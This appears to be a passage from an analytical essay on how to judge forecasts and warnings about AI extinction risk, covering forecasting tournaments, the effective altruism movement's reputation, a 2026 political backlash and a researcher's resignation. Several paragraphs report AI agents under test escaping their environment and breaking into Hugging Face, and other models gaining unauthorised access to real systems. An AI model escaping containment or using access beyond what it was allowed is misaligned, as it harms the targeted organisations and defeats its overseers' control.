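A person who correctly predicted the pace of AI deserves more trust on the next question about its pace, and somewhat more on related ones, because they may have understood the technology better or noticed evidence that others dismissed as hype. But a forecast of catastrophe also depends on questions that a record of predicting AI's results on mathematics tests doesn't cover: what goals AI systems will have, whether people will notice and correct mistakes, and whether an AI could overcome everyone who resisted it.

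The adversarial collaboration shows that much of the disagreement is about whether highly capable AI would cause extinction, rather than whether it will be built. The sceptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100. If they became certain of this and changed nothing else, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13%. They also said in advance how particular advances would change their estimates. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030, 0.10% if it did not, and 0.21% if AI could create and release new AI software by itself. The concerned group's estimate would fall from about 24% to 20% if AI solved new mathematical problems. So neither group can fairly claim that such results prove it right about extinction.

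Timing still matters to some of the sceptics. One said he would see the danger very differently if the question were about the 22nd century or later, since AI would have had longer to become powerful and go wrong. As a group, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years at 30%, counting outcomes much milder than extinction, and placed most of that risk after 2100. If AI is developing faster than they assumed, some of that later danger may come this century. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1% when the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI or a comparable AI would arrive by 2070. Their underestimates of AI progress are therefore a reason to raise their figure, but even 1% is only a third of the experts' 3%.

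Forecasts about dangerous abilities and people's responses to them would be a better test. In one of the few in the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The company did, so people who were already worried had underestimated a danger. But the result concerned one developer's assessment of its own models, and a weapon that a person makes with help from AI is a different threat from an AI that escapes control. Many of the adversarial collaboration's questions are closer to the threat of an AI escaping control, and most of them will have answers by 2030.

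## How outsiders judge the community, and whether origin matters

Few people outside the AI safety community follow forecasting tournaments or read LessWrong. Most outsiders learn about the community from news coverage, which has often focused on its donors, politics and odder ideas.

### FTX and the policy staff in Washington

The most damaging news came in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He had said he went into finance to make a fortune to give away, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, writes that he was the "standard bearer" of effective altruism before his conviction damaged its reputation.

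The size of that damage is uncertain. According to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years. The EA Survey had far fewer respondents in 2024 than in 2022. But both facts concern people in or near the movement. Measuring the scandal's effect on public trust would require polls that asked the same questions before and after it.

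Bankman-Fried's fraud bears on how well the movement's leaders judge people close to them, but not on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, writes that the philosopher William MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012 and became his moral adviser. An outsider who relies on such leaders to say whom to trust should count this against them, though one who checks their arguments about AI has less reason to.

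In 2023 reporters turned to Washington, where donors close to the movement were paying for some of the staff who worked on AI policy. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes "a small army" of effective altruists who dominated the approach to AI in the White House, Congress and think tanks, and mentions observers who thought the movement had become a cult. Most of the accusations made in 2026 were therefore old, but many more people heard them.

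### September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, staff at AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

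Jacob Coxon's posts had 100 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* later put the figure at more than 125 million. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so fewer people must have read the thread. Coxon also gave interviews to the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and CNN.

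Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. That period runs to about 2036, several years longer than Coxon's. Hubinger gave only his own estimate, so his reply does not show how many of his colleagues share it.

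Some of Coxon's qualifications spread less widely than his thread. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Several headlines and reports said he had spent three years at Anthropic, but those years were split between two companies, and he was at Anthropic for only four months. Mint reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He expected the pressure to do so to grow.

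On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, that AI would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

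David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations close to effective altruism. Roytburg (2025) had already reported in Fortune in November that Sacks attributed public distrust of AI to a $1 billion plot by the same supposed network. The administration's posts were also part of a wider effort, and Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* on 17 September that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy.

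A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described a memo that had begun to circulate within the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. Some later reports called it "a White House memo", which sounds more official than Curi and Caputo's description. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families".

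The memo also places Amodei at the foundation of effective altruism. He says he is not a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said that she does not identify with the term. But The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was once Amodei's roommate and is now married to Daniela. Torres, a critic of the Trump administration, also counts Amodei among the very first effective altruists. The people usually named as founders, though, are Karnofsky, his GiveWell colleague Elie Hassenfeld, and the philosophers MacAskill and Toby Ord. The adviser was probably right that Amodei was involved early but wrong to call him a founder.

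The movement had trouble answering because it has no leader or official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads the charity platform Giving What We Can, told AFP this was good, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain the movement to newly curious people. He said global health had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives.

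These answers defend the movement's charitable work better than its warnings about AI. A group can be excellent at choosing malaria charities and still be wrong about AI. Likewise, a critic who finds the movement's views on shrimp absurd still needs a separate argument about AI.

### Are the ideas too strange?

Much of the ridicule concerns animals and people who do not exist yet. *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, a hostile investigation by DataRepublican, reports that the research group Rethink Priorities gives three chickens, or 32 shrimps, the same moral weight as one human. The numbers come from estimates of how intense an animal's good and bad experiences can be compared with a person's. Most people would find such comparisons peculiar, even though, as DataRepublican concedes, Rethink Priorities warns against reading the numbers as absolute ratios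 of worth.

In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) attacks the fears about AI themselves. Greenwood imagines a country that ignores aviation experts and pays young graduates and eccentric bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. In reality, drone regulation came from experienced specialists who spent years on dull, realistic dangers such as collisions with passenger jets.

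The satire is right that time spent on an imaginary danger is lost to real ones, but it assumes, without showing, that the danger from advanced AI is imaginary. Nobody has seen a dog begin to grow thumbs, whereas in July 2026 AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. That incident shows that agents can escape a test environment and do harm outside it, though not that AI could kill everyone. Drone regulators could count collisions and near misses, but nobody has such a record for superintelligent AI, so neither side has long practical experience to draw on.

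The case for worrying about AI does not depend on the movement's most unusual ideas. A 5% chance of human extinction means 400 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive today, without counting future generations, shrimp or digital minds. Longtermism makes the stakes much larger, but someone who rejects it could still consider a 5% risk intolerable. The dispute is then about whether 5% is anywhere near right.

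Some people who take the danger seriously did not learn of it from the movement. Singer notes that in the 1950s Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the possibility of machines taking control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades in academic machine learning before they began to warn about it in 2023. Bengio's safety institute has taken money from donors close to effective altruism, but only after he had made up his mind. Their support shows that people who know the technology well can also worry about it, though surveys of AI researchers are a better guide to how many of their colleagues agree.

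Some officials in the Trump administration also worry about AI. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes almost daily meetings about AI risks among senior officials, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent worried about AI-led cyberattacks on banks. Outside the administration, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley warned in 2025 about AI's harm to children, jobs and safety, according to Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025). None of these people belongs to effective altruism, but they mostly fear things other than extinction, so their support for regulation should not count as support for the community's forecasts.

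### Was the campaign coordinated?

Writers at The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, make this charge most fully. They claim that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated effort to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. They trace who worked with, funded, lived with or dated whom. They also report that the Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that his account was less than a week old and had no followers. Within 15 minutes, they write, three accounts had reposted the thread, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, and a lawyer at Encode AI, which had helped organise the letter.

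If those details are right, Coxon prepared the announcement with a newspaper and probably told a few sympathetic people in advance, as companies do when they launch products. This is coordination, and readers who took the thread for a spontaneous outburst were mistaken. But the Review makes the much larger claim that one network planned how to use three separate events, and it cites no message, document or witness that shows such a plan.

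The personal ties are weak evidence for the larger claim. The field is so small, and has so few funders, that anyone who investigated three prominent events would find such ties whether or not there was a plan. Suppose an investigator would find them 99% of the time if there had been a plan and 95% of the time if there had not. Finding them would then multiply the odds of a plan by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

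Some of the ties the Review reports are also very weak. It repeatedly cites people's accounts on the EA Forum, though anyone can open one, including the movement's critics. It calls the donor Jaan Tallinn the founder and leader of the Future of Life Institute, which had several founders, including the physicist Max Tegmark. It points out that Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, the congressmen who introduced AI bills within days of the news about Hugging Face, had received donations connected with Anthropic. The two had also led a House task force on AI in 2024, which is reason enough for them to act quickly.

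The Review's account of the attack is misleading. Its writers say that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape, but METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. The writers call the attack a "standalone" incident, but Mint reports that Anthropic had also disclosed incidents in which its models broke out of tests or gained access to real computer systems without permission. However effective altruists used the news afterwards, they did not invent it. The Review's writers also accept that a slowdown might reduce existential risk.

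The charge that the community places its people in government rests on better evidence. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes a 2017 speech to effective altruists by Jason Matheny, now head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. He told them that government jobs offered "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior staff could have great influence. A former defence official accused him of deliberately installing people who share his fears. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service, and that RAND does not see AI mainly as an existential threat.

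Encouraging like-minded people to take public jobs is normal politics, and religious groups, unions and industries all do it. It becomes a problem when officials cannot see who is paying for the advice they receive, or when they mistake advice from three connected groups for three independent opinions. Disclosing funding would deal with the first problem. To deal with the second, officials would have to ask each adviser where the opinion came from, much as Clarke recommended for timelines.

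Other critics see a commercial plan. Erickson, a conservative radio host, argues in *The Resurgent Doomers* that Anthropic wants Washington to freeze its competitors in place before free models from Meta catch up. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Sacks has accused the whole "doomer industrial complex", rather than one company, of a strategy of "regulatory capture", which usually means that firms shape regulation to suit themselves. This can happen because large firms can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones, but whether a proposal would favour them depends on its details. A rule that stopped every company from training a more powerful model would hurt Anthropic too, while an expensive licence that only established firms could obtain would help it.

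The commercial accusation is also hard to reconcile with the memo. If Amodei is an ideologue who sincerely expects disaster, he is not inventing the danger to protect his market. A person can have both motives, but then critics need evidence for each. Neither motive explains why Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI and left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

### Whom do the members represent?

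Critics are right about the demographics of the effective altruism movement. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) uses the movement's own survey to show how young, male, white, educated and left-leaning it is, and notes that this makes it easy to caricature. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP that a data-based approach appeals more to people who already make decisions that way, so engineers, programmers and entrepreneurs are more likely to join than humanities graduates.

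Complaints about people in the community come from several political camps. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that White House staff had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". A Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous. From the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that effective altruism helps very rich people present the pursuit of wealth as a service to humanity. Torres, who defended the movement until about 2019, now calls it a dangerous cult.

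Whether the members' similarity matters depends on what they are claiming. How likely an AI system is to escape human control is a question of fact, which a group of young male programmers can get right or wrong. Their similarity gives them more shared blind spots, so outsiders should want people with different knowledge to check their work. But how much risk to accept in return for new medicines or economic growth depends on values, and everyone has to live with the result. Programming skill or a good forecasting record doesn't give anyone the right to make that decision for others.

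The same objection applies to the people who build AI. Coxon made this point himself when he wrote that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the staff chat program. A journalist at Talking Points Memo observed that rationalists and effective altruists are everywhere among both the people developing AI and those warning about it. If they are too unusual to decide how dangerous AI may be allowed to become, they shouldn't decide how fast to build it either. The objection is therefore an argument for public decisions about AI, which could be stricter or more permissive than the community would like.

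Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. So the worry is not confined to an unrepresentative minority, although "moderate" can mean very different probabilities to different people. The poll did not measure how many respondents had heard of effective altruism, or whether they would believe a warning from it. Forlini also writes that opposition to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. One poll cannot establish that, and Coxon's thread and the hacking incidents, which were in the news at the same time, could also explain any growth.

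### When the source of a belief matters

Many attacks on the community invite people to reject a claim because of who makes it. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, which treats the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. A man who predicts rain because he dreamed of a flood has a bad reason, but it may still rain. A journalist at Talking Points Memo avoided the fallacy when writing about effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists. The journalist found much of their thinking absurd and was given "a lot of pause" by the number of them among the people warning about AI, but warned against concluding from this that "AI is fine".

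The pause is justified, because the objection has a better version. Agreement is evidence for a claim only if people would be less likely to agree if it were false. If members of a group would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, because their friends, jobs and sense of purpose depend on doing so, their warning is very weak evidence of danger.

Bayes' theorem shows how little a speaker's opinion can change a listener's estimate of the danger. The table uses invented probabilities for three kinds of speaker and assumes the listener starts with an estimate of 5%.

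| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed member of the community | 90% | 80% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Expert with no stake in the answer | 70% | 20% | 15.6% | 1.9% |
| Investor in AI companies | 20% | 5% | 17.4% | 4.2% |

A community member's warning barely changes a listener's estimate of the danger, but it does not make the danger less likely. Objecting to the warning's origin can at most remove a reason to believe it, which returns the listener to their earlier estimate. Critics who go further and conclude that the danger is a hoax commit the genetic fallacy. People reveal more when they speak against their interests or habits, so an investor who starts to worry, or a committed member who stops worrying, changes the listener's estimate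 far more than either would by saying what was expected.

Ten members who learned their view from one another should not count as ten independent speakers. The calculation covers only the fact that someone gave a warning, not the reasons they offered. If a member publishes an experiment and a sceptic repeats it with the same result, the member's motives no longer matter much.

The result also depends on the 80% in the first row, the chance that members would warn about a technology that was actually safe. Nobody has measured this chance, and critics who rely on the objection should give some evidence that it is so high. The social ties in Berkeley and Oxford are part of such evidence. Some members have publicly moved their forecasts later or lowered their estimates of the risk, which is evidence against a number that high.

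### The same test for companies, investors and sceptics

People who call the danger a hoax have interests too. David Sacks's venture firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups and in SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company. When he joined the government, ethics rules required the firm to sell some but not all of its AI holdings. According to the Wall Street Journal report, some officials privately looked into whether he could profit by blocking regulation. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, and he, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta helped stall a plan for an industry-funded regulator. By the reasoning in the table, reassurance from such people is weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger. Sacks's arguments about regulatory capture could be correct even if he gains from them.

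AI companies that issue warnings are harder to judge. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a claim that its technology may soon be immensely powerful could attract investors. But a claim that the technology may kill everyone could also frighten customers and bring in regulators. Because warnings can help or hurt a company, an outsider should look at what the company gives up. For example, a company that promises to slow down only if every competitor does gives up little until the competitors agree.

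Coxon gave up more than most. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, and that staff receive their first shares after six. That rules out the value of his shares as a motive, and he probably meant what he said. But it does not make his opinion independent. He spent his formative years in London's rationalist circles, according to a Wall Street Journal profile that Talking Points Memo cites, so his warning should count for less than the same warning from a colleague who had never met a rationalist. His reports of private conversations at Anthropic are a different kind of evidence, because he was there and his former colleagues can confirm or deny them. An anonymous survey of staff at several companies would settle the point better than a public exchange between two employees.

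Most academic sceptics have no shares to protect, but their careers can give them a stake. A professor who has spent thirty years on methods that compete with language models may doubt that language models will lead anywhere, whatever the evidence. One who studies present harms such as biased algorithms competes with AI safety for attention and grants. For a long time, a computer scientist who took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously also risked looking foolish. If many kept quiet for that reason, the old academic consensus against the danger was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Critics outside universities can also acquire a stake. Torres, for example, asks readers for paid subscriptions at the top of an essay arguing that effective altruism is terrible.

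If outsiders apply the test to everyone, they will find few speakers whose word alone should sway them much. The test gives more weight to people who had nothing to gain or who lost something by changing their minds, and to evidence that an opponent can check.

### Reaching a wider public

Some members have concluded that the community should stop relying on experts and insiders. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, organises street protests in several countries to call for a halt to developing more powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute has paid online creators to make videos about AI, and 80,000 Hours now makes its own. The Centre for Effective Altruism wants to explain the movement better. Robinson took the attendance at the Centre's New York conference in October 2026 as a sign of recovery.

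Attendance, protest turnout and view counts measure how many people an effort reached, not what they believed afterwards. Coxon's thread reached far more people than any protest, and the Review counted 27 members of Congress who reposted it. But nobody can say how many minds it changed, because his readers were also hearing about AI agents that had attacked real companies. People who were already worried were probably the most likely to share it.

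The value of wider support as evidence would also depend on how people came to their views. New supporters who know a field such as banking, nursing or power stations can test the community's claims against things its members do not know. Those who have only watched a persuasive video add no new evidence. Training creators to present the arguments makes this second kind of support more likely, unless the training also covers the best objections.

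A poll could measure how much the community's reputation makes people less likely to believe its warnings. Pollsters could show the same warning about AI to several random groups of people, attributing it to an effective altruist for one group, a university computer scientist for another, a former employee of an AI company for a third and nobody for a fourth. Any difference in how many people believed it would be due to the source. Repeating the poll with a reassuring message from an investor would show whether the public is equally skeptical of both sides.
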